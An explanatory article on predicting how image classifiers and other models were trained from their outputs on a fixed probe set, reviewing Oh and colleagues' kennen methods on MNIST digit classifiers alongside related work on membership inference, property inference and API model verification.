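# Predicting how a model was trained from its outputs on a fixed set of queries

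## Training attributes, probe sets and classifiers of models

Developers train a machine learning model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples. They choose the adjustment method, the amount of data, the model's size and much else. Users rarely learn what these choices were, but the choices can leave traces in the model's outputs. For example, two programs that recognise handwritten digits will usually both identify a clear 7, but they may assign different probabilities to 1 or 9, and that difference can depend on how their developers trained them.

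Researchers use a classifier to exploit such differences. They send a fixed list of queries, the *probe set*, to many *reference models* whose training is known, and train the classifier to predict training choices from the answers. They then send the same queries to a *target model* whose training is unknown, and the classifier predicts its training choices from its answers. Each property predicted, such as the number of parameters, is a *training attribute*. The classifier is called a *metamodel* because its inputs are the outputs of other models. *Output-only access* to the target model is enough, meaning that researchers can send queries and read answers but can't see the model's internals or training records.

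Outsiders have reason to predict how a model was trained, because developers disclose little. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators. The mean score was 41, down 17 points in a year. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero on information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The index's paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists training data and training compute among the subjects companies are most opaque about. An auditor who wants to check such facts without a company's help has to work from the model's answers.

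Many customers reach a model through an API, an interface that lets programs query it over the internet, and a reseller often runs that API. Bruckner (2026) observes in *One Token Is Enough* that these customers have no technical way to confirm that the advertised model is the one answering. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) cites an audit in which 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed in distribution from those of Meta's own weights.

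Developers want to know how much their models' ordinary answers reveal, because details that leak this way are hard to keep secret. Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* that companies usually hide a model's internals to protect intellectual property or private training data, and that an attacker who learns the architecture can fool the model more often.

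### What training leaves in a model

A trained model is a function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x)$. For a digit classifier, the input might be an image of 28 by 28 pixels and the output ten probabilities, one per digit. In a neural network, layers of simple units pass numbers to one another, and adjustable *parameters*, or weights, set the strength of each connection. The *architecture* is the number and kind of layers and the number of parameters. Training uses the *training data* to set the parameters' values.

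It does so in many small steps. At each step the software measures the model's error on some examples and computes the gradient $g$, which shows how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. The *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into new parameter values. Three of them recur in the experiments on this subject:

- *SGD* (stochastic gradient descent) moves every parameter against its gradient, scaled by a common learning rate $\eta$: $w \leftarrow w - \eta g$.
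- *RMSprop*, in the definition on University of Toronto lecture slides, divides each parameter's learning rate by a running average of the sizes of its recent gradients.
- *Adam* scales its steps in a similar way but follows a running average of the gradient; Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, also correct both averages for having started at zero.

The *batch size* is the number of examples used to compute each gradient. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (Deng, Wang et al., 2025) explains that larger batches give steadier gradients, while the noise from smaller batches can help a model perform better on new data. Batch size therefore affects the resulting model as well as the speed of training.

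*Dropout* switches units off at random during training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced a version in which each unit between input and output had a 50% chance of being switched off each time the network processed a training example, so no unit could rely on particular others being active. After training, all the units ran, with their outgoing weights halved because twice as many were now active. Current practice makes the correction during training instead. As *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) describes, the software scales up the remaining units' signals whenever dropout is on. This keeps the signals' expected size the same in training and testing, and the finished model normally runs without dropout.

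The number of layers is a property of the trained model that answers the queries. Dropout, batch size and the optimiser are used only during training, so they can affect the answers only through the parameter values they led to. They do have some effect. Hinton and colleagues give 160 errors on 10,000 test digits as the best published result for a standard network without special tricks, and they got about 130 with dropout and a cap on the size of the weights. But a net change of about 30 errors in 10,000 is a weak signal for an outsider who sees only the labels.

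### The inference in steps

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Fix the probe set, $n$ queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in a set order.
2. Gather reference models with known attributes, usually by training them for the purpose, and record each one's outputs on the probe set.
3. Train the metamodel $m$ to predict the attribute $y$ from those outputs.
4. Send the probe set to the target $g$, feed the outputs to the metamodel and read off its prediction.

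The third step is ordinary supervised learning, except that each training example is a whole model. In a simplified form of the notation that Oh and colleagues use, it looks for metamodel parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{f}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(m_\theta(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n)),\; y_f\big)\Big]$$

Here $f$ ranges over the reference models, $y_f$ is the true attribute of model $f$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the metamodel gives the true value a high probability. The metamodel takes each model's outputs as a single row of numbers, so a hundred images with ten probabilities each make a row of 1,000. The outputs must be in the same query order for every model, so that the metamodel compares different models' outputs for the same query.

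Most of the risk is in the second step. The metamodel learns regularities among the reference models that may not hold for a target trained on other data or with other settings, a mismatch known as *distribution shift*. It can also only choose from a fixed set of answers. Deng and colleagues cover a newer optimiser called Lion, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient. A metamodel trained to distinguish SGD, Adam and RMSprop will still assign a target trained with Lion to one of those three, perhaps with high confidence. A broader set of reference models helps but takes more computing to build, and *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists heavy computing needs among the practical obstacles to the method.

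### What a target returns

How much can be learned from a model's answers depends on their form. The most informative form is a full list of probabilities, one per class. Some services return only a ranking, with the most likely class first, and others return a single label. Language models mostly return text.

*Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* (2026) treats access to labels only, to probabilities, and to parameters as separate levels. In logistic regression, access to probabilities can be enough to recover the parameters. The model converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, and anyone with precise enough probabilities and suitable queries can reverse that conversion and solve for the weights exactly. The weights of neural networks are not as easy to recover, which is one reason to predict training attributes instead.

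Text answers must first be converted to numbers, because a metamodel works on numbers. *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (2026) builds on methods that convert each answer into a vector. Parikh restricts answers to one word and counts them. Language models also commonly choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers, and an investigator may have to ask it several times.

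### From properties of the data to properties of the training

The idea of training a classifier on other classifiers goes back to *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2015). The motivation was commercial rivalry. If a competitor's speech recogniser outperforms yours and both use the same standard algorithm, the advantage probably lies in the training data, so you would want to know what that data contains.

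They assumed complete access to the model, and their "meta-classifier", a decision tree, took the model's internals as input rather than its outputs. In one experiment they trained speech recognisers with and without Indian-accented English, then described each recogniser by its stored statistics for each speech sound. The tree correctly classified about 91% of these descriptions. With only the five most informative sounds, accuracy rose to about 97%.

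A second experiment used 70 classifiers that separated web traffic from another kind of network traffic. For half of them, all the web traffic in the training data went to Google's search engine, and for the other half none of it did. The tree again did well, with precision and recall of at least 93% for the classifiers trained on Google traffic. This result seems less impressive because the tree worked from "support vectors", which are training records that the classifier stores, so it could succeed largely by recognising Google traffic among those records. Ateniese and colleagues also say that they used strongly biased training sets that a vendor would be unlikely to ship. Their experiments show that a trained model can reveal information about its training data as a whole, under conditions that make this information easier to extract.

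Oh and colleagues predicted attributes from a model's answers to queries instead of its internals. They also extended the list of attributes beyond training data to include architecture and optimisation, for a total of twelve attributes for their digit classifiers.

### Three questions that get confused

Predicting how a model was trained is different from identifying which model it is. Identification, the problem Parikh and Bruckner work on, matches a target against a list of known models and returns a name. If that model is well documented, its documentation gives its attributes. Identification reveals little about a model missing from the list, whereas a metamodel can in principle still predict that model's attributes. Attributes are not enough to identify a model, because two networks trained with the same settings from different random starting points share every attribute but are different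 models.

Membership inference predicts whether a given record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) train a classifier on the outputs of "shadow models", which are stand-ins whose training is known. Metamodels for training attributes are trained in a similar way, which is probably why people confuse the two problems. But membership inference queries the model with the record itself, and it relies on models often behaving differently on examples they trained on. For models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's. A metamodel for training attributes instead sends every model the same probe set and predicts a fact about the whole model.

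Facts about the training data are a borderline case of training attributes. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) uses the term "property inference" for learning something general about the data, such as the proportion of women in it. This is the same task as attribute inference, and the paper performs it with a classifier trained on concatenated outputs. Oh and colleagues classify the work of Ateniese and colleagues as membership inference, which seems wrong, since Ateniese and colleagues explicitly say they are not trying to learn about individual records.

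The distinction matters in practice because a defence against one can fail against the other. Differential privacy adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result, which protects against membership inference. Ateniese and colleagues applied it to a simple model that classified network traffic and reported that they could still easily tell whether the training data included Google traffic. They again had full access to the model, but the same limitation applies without it, because hiding each record does not hide what thousands of records have in common.

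### Scoring a guess

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the *chance level*, the accuracy of random guessing. The chance level is 50% for a yes/no attribute and 33.3% for one with three possible values.

Uneven test sets can also make accuracy misleading. In the accent experiment, 774 of the 1,016 test descriptions came from recognisers without Indian-accented training data, so a program that always answered "not Indian" would have scored 76%. *Class-balanced accuracy* corrects for this by computing the accuracy for each true value separately and averaging the results. The same program would score 100% on one group and 0% on the other, which averages to 50%, the chance level.

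Attributes with different numbers of values still need a common scale. The *share of possible gain* is the part of the distance between chance and perfection that a metamodel covers:

$$\text{share of possible gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{100\% - \text{chance}}$$

Oh and colleagues' metamodel placed digit classifiers in the right one of eight size bands 41.7% of the time, and was right 54.0% of the time about whether a classifier combined several networks. Relative to chance, it did better on size, despite the lower raw accuracy. Chance is 12.5% for the size bands, so the metamodel achieved (41.7 − 12.5) / 87.5, or 33%, of the possible improvement over chance. For the yes/no attribute, where chance is 50%, it achieved (54.0 − 50) / 50, or 8%. This measure gives no credit for near misses, so a guess one size band away from the truth counts as badly as a guess seven bands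 away.

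## Predicting twelve attributes of digit classifiers from 100 images

Oh and colleagues worked with handwritten digits because digit classifiers are quick to train. Each takes about five minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train 10,000 in about 40 days of processor time. They judged that training as many larger image classifiers would take too much computation. They call the version of their method with a fixed probe set *kennen-o*, from the German *kennen*, "to know", and "o" for the outputs that the metamodel takes as input.

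The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. According to *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*, about 250 people wrote the digits in the 60,000 training images. Half of these images came from US Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students. Different people wrote the digits in the 10,000 test images.

### Building the collection

Every network in the collection has two to four convolutional blocks, followed by two to four fully connected blocks and a final layer that produces the ten probabilities.

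A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the *kernel*, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so it can detect the same small pattern anywhere. The kernels here measure 3 by 3 or 5 by 5. Some networks follow each convolution with *max pooling*, which keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 square. Each block then applies an *activation function*, a curve that transforms every unit's signal. Without one, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The collection uses four:

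- ReLU replaces negative signals with zero.
- PReLU multiplies negative signals by a slope that the network learns.
- ELU bends negative signals smoothly towards a floor.
- Tanh squeezes every signal into the range from −1 to 1.

Each unit in a fully connected block receives every output of the previous layer. These blocks also apply an activation function, and in half of the networks they use dropout.

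Within this skeleton Oh and colleagues varied nine settings: the activation function, dropout, pooling, kernel size, the number of convolutional layers, the number of fully connected layers, the optimiser, the batch size and the training images. For the last of these, a network trained on all 60,000 images, on one of two separate halves, or on one of four separate quarters, which makes seven possible subsets. The number of combinations is

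$$4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 \times 7 = 18{,}144$$

They also allowed 1,000 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. That gives about 18 million possible networks. They picked 10,000 of these at random and trained each one for 100 passes through its training data.

Oh and colleagues then discarded every network that scored below 98% on held-out digits, so that the collection would resemble classifiers people would really use. This left 8,582 networks. Some of these differed only in their seeds, and they combined such networks into ensembles, in which several networks answer jointly, bringing the total to 11,282. A random 5,000 became reference models and another 1,000 became targets.

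Nine of the twelve attributes are the settings above. The other three are whether the model is an ensemble, its number of parameters (which follows from its architecture), and its data size (which follows from its training subset).

A metamodel could predict some attributes from accuracy alone if, for example, networks trained with Adam were better at reading digits. Oh and colleagues checked for this and found that median accuracy was between 98.5% and 98.7% for almost every value of every attribute they tabulated. Data size is the exception, with medians of 99.0% for the full set, 98.8% for halves and 98.5% for quarters. But the difference between the full set and quarters amounts to half an image in a probe set of 100, so counting a network's mistakes would reveal little even about data size.

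### The metamodel and its objective

The probe set is 100 images picked at random from the validation set. The networks almost certainly never trained on these images, since the largest training subset uses all 60,000 of MNIST's training images. Each network's answers form a row of 1,000 probabilities, ten per image.

A good digit classifier gives most of the probability to the right digit on most images, so the most likely digit is nearly the same for every network. Networks differ mainly in the small probabilities they give the other nine digits. When the metamodel was given only the most likely digit, its average accuracy was 39.5%, barely above chance.

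The metamodel is a neural network. The row passes through two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and then into twelve output layers, or *heads*, one per attribute. The optimiser head, for example, has three outputs, for SGD, Adam and RMSprop. In preliminary tests this network did better than linear classifiers, which can only add up weighted outputs. That suggests some attributes are reflected more in combinations of probabilities than in any single probability.

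The published descriptions differ on the metamodel's size. *Whitening Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues), the first version of the paper, gives 50 hidden units, while the later version and Oh's 2018 doctoral dissertation, *Image Manipulation against Learned Models*, give 1,000. The kennen-o results from full probabilities are the same to the decimal in all three, so the later figure probably corrects the description rather than reflecting a new experiment.

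Training the metamodel means solving the minimisation problem given earlier, now with one loss for each of the twelve attributes:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{f\sim\mathcal{F}}\left[\,\sum_{a=1}^{12} \mathcal{L}\Big(m^{a}_{\theta}\big([f(x^i)]_{i=1}^{n}\big),\; y^{a}\Big)\right]$$

As before, $f$ is a reference network, $\theta$ stands for the metamodel's weights, and $[f(x^i)]_{i=1}^{n}$ is the row of outputs, here for $n = 100$ images. The other symbols have these meanings:

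- $\mathcal{F}$ is the distribution of networks that $f$ comes from. In practice the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the 5,000 reference models.
- $a$ counts through the twelve attributes, and $y^a$ is the network's true value for attribute $a$.
- $m^a_\theta$ is the metamodel's head for attribute $a$, which gives a probability to each possible value.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the *cross-entropy loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the true value.

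Suppose a reference network was trained with Adam. The optimiser head's loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36, if it gives Adam a probability of 0.7, and 2.30 if it gives Adam 0.1. The software adjusts $\theta$ by SGD to reduce the sum of the twelve heads' losses, going through the reference models 200 times. For a target, each head predicts the value to which it gives the highest probability.

The objective gives every reference model the same weight, so common attribute values count for more in training than rare ones. This makes no difference for most attributes, because their values are about equally common. But 57% of the models were trained on a quarter of the data and only 15% on all of it, and only about 24% are ensembles. Oh and colleagues score the predictions by class-balanced accuracy, which weights each value equally. This mismatch between training and scoring probably lowers the metamodel's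 scores for data size and ensembles.

### The twelve results

With full probabilities, kennen-o averaged 73.4% accuracy, against a chance level of 34.9%. It got about nine of a network's twelve attributes right, while guessing would get about four. The table gives the full results, ordered by share of possible gain.

| Attribute | Possible values | Chance (%) | Accuracy (%) | Share of possible gain (%) |
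|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.9 | 90 |
| Dropout | yes, no | 50.0 | 94.6 | 89 |
| Data split | seven subsets | 14.3 | 90.0 | 88 |
| Activation | ReLU, PReLU, ELU, tanh | 25.0 | 80.6 | 74 |
| Kernel size | 3, 5 | 50.0 | 84.6 | 69 |
| Fully connected layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 77.3 | 66 |
| Data size | all, half, quarter | 33.3 | 73.8 | 61 |
| Optimiser | SGD, Adam, RMSprop | 33.3 | 71.8 | 58 |
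| Convolutional layers | 2, 3, 4 | 33.3 | 67.1 | 51 |
| Number of parameters | eight bands | 12.5 | 41.7 | 33 |
| Batch size | 64, 128, 256 | 33.3 | 50.4 | 26 |
| Ensemble | yes, no | 50.0 | 54.0 | 8 |

Oh and colleagues give the accuracy for data size as 73.8% in their table but as 71.8%, the figure for the optimiser, in the text of the paper. The dissertation repeats the mismatch. The table is almost certainly right, because the twelve accuracies average 73.4% only if the one for data size is 73.8%.

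Ranking these attributes by raw accuracy would change their order, because their chance levels differ. Kernel size would rank above the activation function. Ensemble would rank above batch size, even though accuracy is close to chance for ensemble and 17 points above chance for batch size.

Dropout and data split have nearly equal shares of the possible gain, but the data-split prediction conveys more information because it picks out one of seven subsets, while the dropout prediction answers a yes/no question. Measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a question with two equally likely answers, the dropout prediction conveys about 0.7 bits and the data-split prediction about 2.1. These figures assume that the possible values are equally common and that the errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers.

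### Training choices are as readable as architecture

On average, the attributes that matter only during training are as easy to predict as those that describe a single network's architecture, even though only the architecture takes part in computing the answers. The average share of possible gain is 64% both for the five training attributes (dropout, data split, data size, optimiser and batch size) and for the six architecture attributes.

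The spread of scores within each group is much wider than the gap between the groups. The score is 89% for dropout and 26% for batch size, although both act only during training. Whether outputs can reveal how a model was trained therefore depends on the training choice, even for these small networks.

The weakest results can mean either that the outputs contain little information about those attributes or that this metamodel failed to extract it.

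The ensemble result is the only one that could be mostly luck. It is only four points above chance, and because only about 240 of the 1,000 targets should be ensembles, random variation could move the class-balanced accuracy by nearly two points in either direction. Still, the outputs do seem to contain more information about ensembling than this result shows, because accuracy rose to 62.4% when Oh and colleagues gave the metamodel only the ranking of the ten digits. The ranking can be worked out from the probabilities, so the first metamodel had this information but did not use it.

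Data size is a clearer case of missed information. A network's training subset determines its data size, so a network trained on the second quarter must have trained on 15,000 images. Yet kennen-o predicted the subset with 90.0% accuracy and the size with only 73.8%. Reading the size off the predicted subset would have worked better than using the size head. The 90.0% is an average over seven subsets. In the worst case for inferring size, the metamodel is right about every network trained on a half or a quarter and about only 30% of those trained on the full set, because (30 + 6 × 100) / 7 = 90. The accuracy on size would then be (30 + 100 + 100) / 3, or about 77%, which is still higher than 73.8%. The objective doesn't require the twelve heads to agree, so the metamodel can predict a quarter with one head and a half with another.

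The metamodel predicted the number of parameters as one of eight bands, which double from $2^{14}$ (about 16,000) to $2^{21}$ (about 2 million), and the scoring gave no credit for a near miss. Oh and colleagues found that it confused neighbouring bands more often than distant ones, so its accuracy of 41.7% understates how well it could tell a small network from a large one. They saw the same pattern for batch size and for the numbers of layers, where the metamodel confused two layers with three more often than two with four. They argue, plausibly, that it had learned something about size and depth themselves, since errors based on accidental quirks would not tend to fall on the nearest value.

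More reference models would also help. Oh and colleagues trained metamodels on between 100 and 5,000 of them. The gains shrank as they added models, but accuracy was still rising at 5,000. The metamodel has about two million weights, which is a lot to fit to 5,000 examples. The figures in the table are therefore best read as a lower bound on how much one can learn about networks from this collection using 100 sets of probabilities.

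### What the data-split result means

The 90.0% accuracy for data split shows that kennen-o can usually identify which of seven known subsets a model was trained on, not that it can recover the training data from the model's outputs. Oh and colleagues had all seven subsets and trained hundreds of reference models on each, so the metamodel could learn what networks trained on the same subset have in common. It never reconstructs an image, and its data-split head would still have chosen one of the seven subsets if a target had been trained on an eighth.

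The result is still strong. The subsets all come from the same source and show the same ten digits, so they don't differ in anything as obvious as an accent or a missing digit. None of the query images are in the subsets, so the metamodel can't rely on a network having memorised them. The most likely explanation is that networks trained on the same 15,000 images learn the same small biases, such as a slight tendency to classify a certain kind of 9 as a 4, and that these biases also affect their outputs on new images.

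*Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models* has a similar design and the same limitation. Its models predict how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy, and each was trained on some combination of six public patient groups. A classifier takes each model's outputs on the same 100 patients and predicts which groups were in that model's training data. The paper states that the attack chooses among known candidate groups and can't discover unknown ones.

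Its results also suggest that small differences between training sets are harder to detect, at least for neural networks. With access to probabilities, the classifier correctly identified 86% of the group labels for small neural networks, where chance is 50%. Accuracy fell to 54% when it had to distinguish networks trained on one group of 964 patients from networks trained on those patients plus 35 others. But for logistic regression models averaged over repeated training runs, a common practice in medicine, it detected the 35 extra patients 92% of the time. The digit experiment is an easier case because any two subsets differ by at least 15,000 images, so its 90% accuracy gives no reason to expect that someone could detect a few dozen images added to a digit classifier's training set.

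An auditor could use this kind of test to check a specific suspicion, such as whether a competitor trained on a dataset that the auditor also has. The auditor would have to train reference models with and without that dataset and have a good idea of what else the competitor used.

### Limits of the design

All twelve results come from one task and one skeleton. Oh and colleagues also tried kennen-o on larger classifiers that sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. They couldn't train thousands of these, so they used 19 that others had already trained, from five architecture families. With 100 queries, the metamodel identified the right family 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The approach can therefore work beyond digits, at least for telling apart broad designs. But they predicted nothing else about these networks, so the evidence on optimisers,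 dropout and batch size comes only from MNIST.

The attributes are also coarser than their names suggest. The dropout attribute records only whether a model used dropout. A developer who wants to know a competitor's recipe would also want the dropout rate, but the experiment did not test whether outputs could distinguish a 10% rate from a 50% rate. Batch size and optimiser take only three values each.

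Every network used the same learning rate, 0.1, and the same momentum, 0.5, which determines how much of each step carries over into the next. Developers normally choose the learning rate to suit the optimiser, so the 71.8% for the optimiser may partly reflect how differently SGD, Adam and RMSprop behave at that rate. Oh and colleagues also removed poor classifiers from the collection.

The random division into references and targets makes the test easier still. Oh and colleagues describe the two groups as disjoint but drawn from the same distribution. Some targets are therefore closely related to references, either because the two networks differ only in the seed or because the two ensembles are built from the same networks. Oh and colleagues warn that prediction becomes arbitrarily easy if the reference set includes models similar to the target, but they describe no step that keeps an ensemble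 and its members in the same group.

The counts of networks and ensembles imply, very roughly, that four in ten targets have such a relative. A metamodel that recognised all of these and guessed at random on the rest would score about 70% on dropout and 60% on batch size. Kennen-o scored 94.6% on dropout, so relatives alone can't explain that result. It scored 50.4% on batch size, which relatives could in principle explain entirely, although its tendency to confuse neighbouring batch sizes is some evidence against this.

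The method's most serious practical limit is that the reference and target models were trained on images from the same pool. *DREAM* (2023), a later method for the same problem, starts from the objection that outsiders can rarely get a target's training data, especially when the target runs on a public machine learning platform.

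## How the form of the output and the choice of queries change the result

Kennen-o averages 73.4% accuracy when the target models return all ten probabilities for every image. Many services return less, such as a ranking or a single label, so Oh and colleagues trained the metamodel again on less detailed versions of the same outputs, still with 100 images.

| What the target returns for each image | Average of twelve attributes (%) | Dropout (%) | Optimiser (%) | Ensemble (%) |
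|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten probabilities | 73.4 | 94.6 | 71.8 | 54.0 |
| Ranking of the ten digits | 69.7 | 93.8 | 65.3 | 62.4 |
| Least likely digit | 54.4 | 80.0 | 53.6 | 52.8 |
| Most likely digit | 39.5 | 56.9 | 36.1 | 50.0 |
| Chance | 34.9 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

The metamodel keeps about 90% of its lead over chance when a ranking replaces the probabilities. Its accuracy on dropout hardly changes. Its accuracy on the activation function falls the most, from 80.6% to 63.7%, so the sizes of the probabilities evidently matter for that attribute as well as their order.

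When each output is a single label, the result depends heavily on which label it is. The least likely digit preserves about half of the lead over chance, and the most likely digit only about an eighth. Oh and colleagues say that 100 single-label outputs reveal a great deal about a model, but their figures support this only for the least likely digit, and a service that returns one label will return the most likely one.

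### Why accurate classifiers differ mainly in their wrong answers

A typical network in the collection misreads one or two images in 100. Two such networks therefore give different labels on at most two or three images in the probe set, so the labels give the metamodel very little information. Still, given only the most likely digit for each image, the metamodel picked the right training subset 30.7% of the time, about twice the chance level of 14.3%.

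The loss used to train a digit classifier depends only on the probability the network gives the right digit. Training therefore pushes all the networks towards the same top answer, but it doesn't directly control how they divide the remaining probability among the nine wrong digits. That division depends on the architecture, the optimiser and the data, so it can reveal them.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed how much information these small probabilities hold. They trained a small digit-recognition network to imitate a large one's probabilities on images of every digit except 3. After they corrected its tendency to answer "3" too rarely, the small network recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. Everything it learned about 3s came from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

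The same pattern appears in larger image classifiers. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tried to identify networks from a known list of over 1,000, made up of 35 ImageNet classifiers and modified versions of them. A single photograph can separate all 35 by their top label only if each gives a different label, which means at least 34 are wrong. Such photographs must be very rare, because each classifier is right more than 70% of the time. But when the targets returned their top five labels in order, one ordinary photograph was enough to trace 90% of them to the right original network or group of variants. For the digit classifiers, the biggest improvement came from adding the second most likely label, and each further label added less.

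For language models, the closest equivalent to a list of probabilities is the *log probabilities* that some services return for the most likely next *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used them to detect whether a model had changed. They tested methods on 290 altered versions of five open models. Each method's score was the probability that it would rate an altered model as more different from the original than an unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. Their method, which sends the letter "x" and reads the log probabilities of the first token of the reply, scored 0.915, compared with 0.670 for a test that compares samples of text. At GPT-4.1's prices, running their method hourly for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $146 for the text test.

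Text can work nearly as well as log probabilities if the tester pays for enough of it. Another test, which used answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, scored 0.878 and cost $332 a year. This matters because log probabilities are often unavailable. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them.

### An anomaly in the ensemble results

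The metamodel detected ensembles better from rankings than from probabilities, even though the probabilities determine the ranking. With 1,000 targets, the eight-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance. The metamodel also predicted the number of parameters more accurately from rankings, at 44.1% against 41.7%, but that gap could be due to chance.

The metamodel probably did worse with probabilities because the informative numbers are tiny. In an example from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a network shown an image of a 2 assigns a probability of one in a million to the digit 3 and one in a billion to the digit 7. If another network swapped these two probabilities, the ranking of the two digits would reverse, but the two inputs to the metamodel would each change by only about a millionth. The metamodel multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, so such a small change has almost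 no effect unless some weights are enormous.

Rankings don't have this problem, because Oh and colleagues converted them into numbers that shrink by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If that factor were a half, the second digit would get 0.25 and the third 0.125, and swapping them would change both inputs noticeably. Giving the metamodel base-10 logarithms of the probabilities would be a simple remedy, since it turns $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-9}$ into −6 and −9, but Oh and colleagues don't report testing this.

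Someone who tried only the probabilities would have wrongly concluded that ensembling leaves almost no trace in a model's answers. Proving that an attribute can't be detected takes a mathematical argument about the outputs, not just a low score.

### Number of queries and number of reference models

Most of what kennen-o can learn from ordinary digits comes from the first 100 or so. Average accuracy levelled off at about 500.

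The choice of digit images made little difference to the accuracy of Oh and colleagues' metamodels. They drew 100 random probe sets of each size (1, 10 and 100 images), trained a metamodel on each set, and reported a standard deviation in accuracy of 1.2 percentage points. This figure seems to refer to the smaller sets, where chance matters more, so the variation with 100 images is probably smaller still. But every set came from the same pool of handwritten digits, so this doesn't show that other kinds of query would work equally well.

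The number of reference models limits accuracy more than the number of queries does, since accuracy was still rising at 5,000 models. Training another 5,000 networks would also take about 20 days of processor time, while sending a digit classifier a few hundred more images takes almost none.

*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* gives a mathematical reason why extra queries can't make up for too few reference models. Suppose that models differ in $r$ ways that matter for a yes/no attribute, and that a random query has at most a probability $\rho$ of revealing nothing about any one of them. The probability that $m$ random queries all miss a particular difference is then at most $\rho^m$. The paper proves that, given enough reference models, the probability that even the best classifier does no better than guessing is at most

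$$r\rho^m + \gamma(n)$$

where $n$ is the number of reference models and $\gamma(n)$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. With $r = 5$ and $\rho = 0.7$, the first term is 0.14 for 10 queries and 0.004 for 20. More queries do nothing to the second term. In the paper's simulations, failures became rarer as queries were added, but only down to a floor set by the number of reference models.

### Images made for the purpose

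Oh and colleagues also tried designing the queries instead of drawing them from a dataset. Their method *kennen-i* ("i" for input) makes one image that reveals one attribute.

Training a digit classifier normally means keeping the images fixed and adjusting the weights until the network gives the right digits. Kennen-i keeps the weights of the reference networks fixed and adjusts the pixels of one image until the networks' answers match their own attributes. For max pooling, the aim is an image that networks with max pooling read as a 1 and networks without it read as a 0. In the notation used earlier, the method looks for the image $x$ that solves

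$$\min_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{f}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, y_f\big)\big]$$

where $y_f$ is now a digit that stands for the attribute value of network $f$. The investigator sends the finished image to the target and reads the attribute directly from the digit it returns.

This single label was enough to predict whether a network used max pooling with 94.8% accuracy. Kennen-o reached 94.9% using 1,000 probabilities, but only 58.8% using the most likely digit for each of 100 ordinary images. The top label is much more informative here because the image isn't a picture of any digit. Accurate networks will give a clear 7 the same label, but their labels can differ for an image that has no right answer.

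Kennen-i also predicted kernel size well, with 88.5% accuracy. Oh and colleagues suggest that it does well on these two attributes because both are closely tied to the spatial structure of the image. It did worse on training choices, with 77.0% for dropout and 45.7% for the optimiser, and its 46.5% for ensembles was below chance. Its average accuracy was 52.7%. Each attribute needs its own image, and with a digit classifier the method can't distinguish more than ten values of an attribute.

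*Kennen-io* removes both limits by combining the two approaches. It uses 100 designed images and gives all the resulting probabilities to a metamodel that predicts the twelve attributes together. It has the same objective as kennen-o but adjusts the pixels of the queries as well as the metamodel's weights. Oh and colleagues first trained the metamodel on ordinary digits, then alternated between improving the images and improving the metamodel.

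Average accuracy rose to 80.1%, higher than with any of the 100 random sets of ordinary digits. Accuracy in predicting the number of convolutional layers improved most, from 67.1% to 80.3%, while accuracy for the optimiser rose from 71.8% to 79.3%. Dropout had less room to improve and reached 95.8%, and batch size reached only 54.3%. Oh and colleagues note on a conference poster that kennen-io was the best method for every attribute except ensembles. Its accuracy there was 60.2%, slightly below the 62.4% that the metamodel achieved from rankings of ordinary digits, which fits the idea that the metamodel makes poor use of small probabilities.

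The main drawback is that the queries look unnatural. An operator who expects handwritten digits could notice and block them, whereas kennen-o's queries look like normal use. This matters less to an auditor who has no need to hide. Both design methods also require calculating how each reference network's answer would change with every pixel, so they can't use reference models that are available only through an API, although the target can be.

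A compromise is to choose informative queries from among natural ones. Oh and colleagues left this for future work and expected it to make a strong attack. Maho and colleagues later used this approach for identification, choosing each photograph to leave as few candidates as possible given the answers so far. They needed at most five photographs, even when the target returned only its top label.

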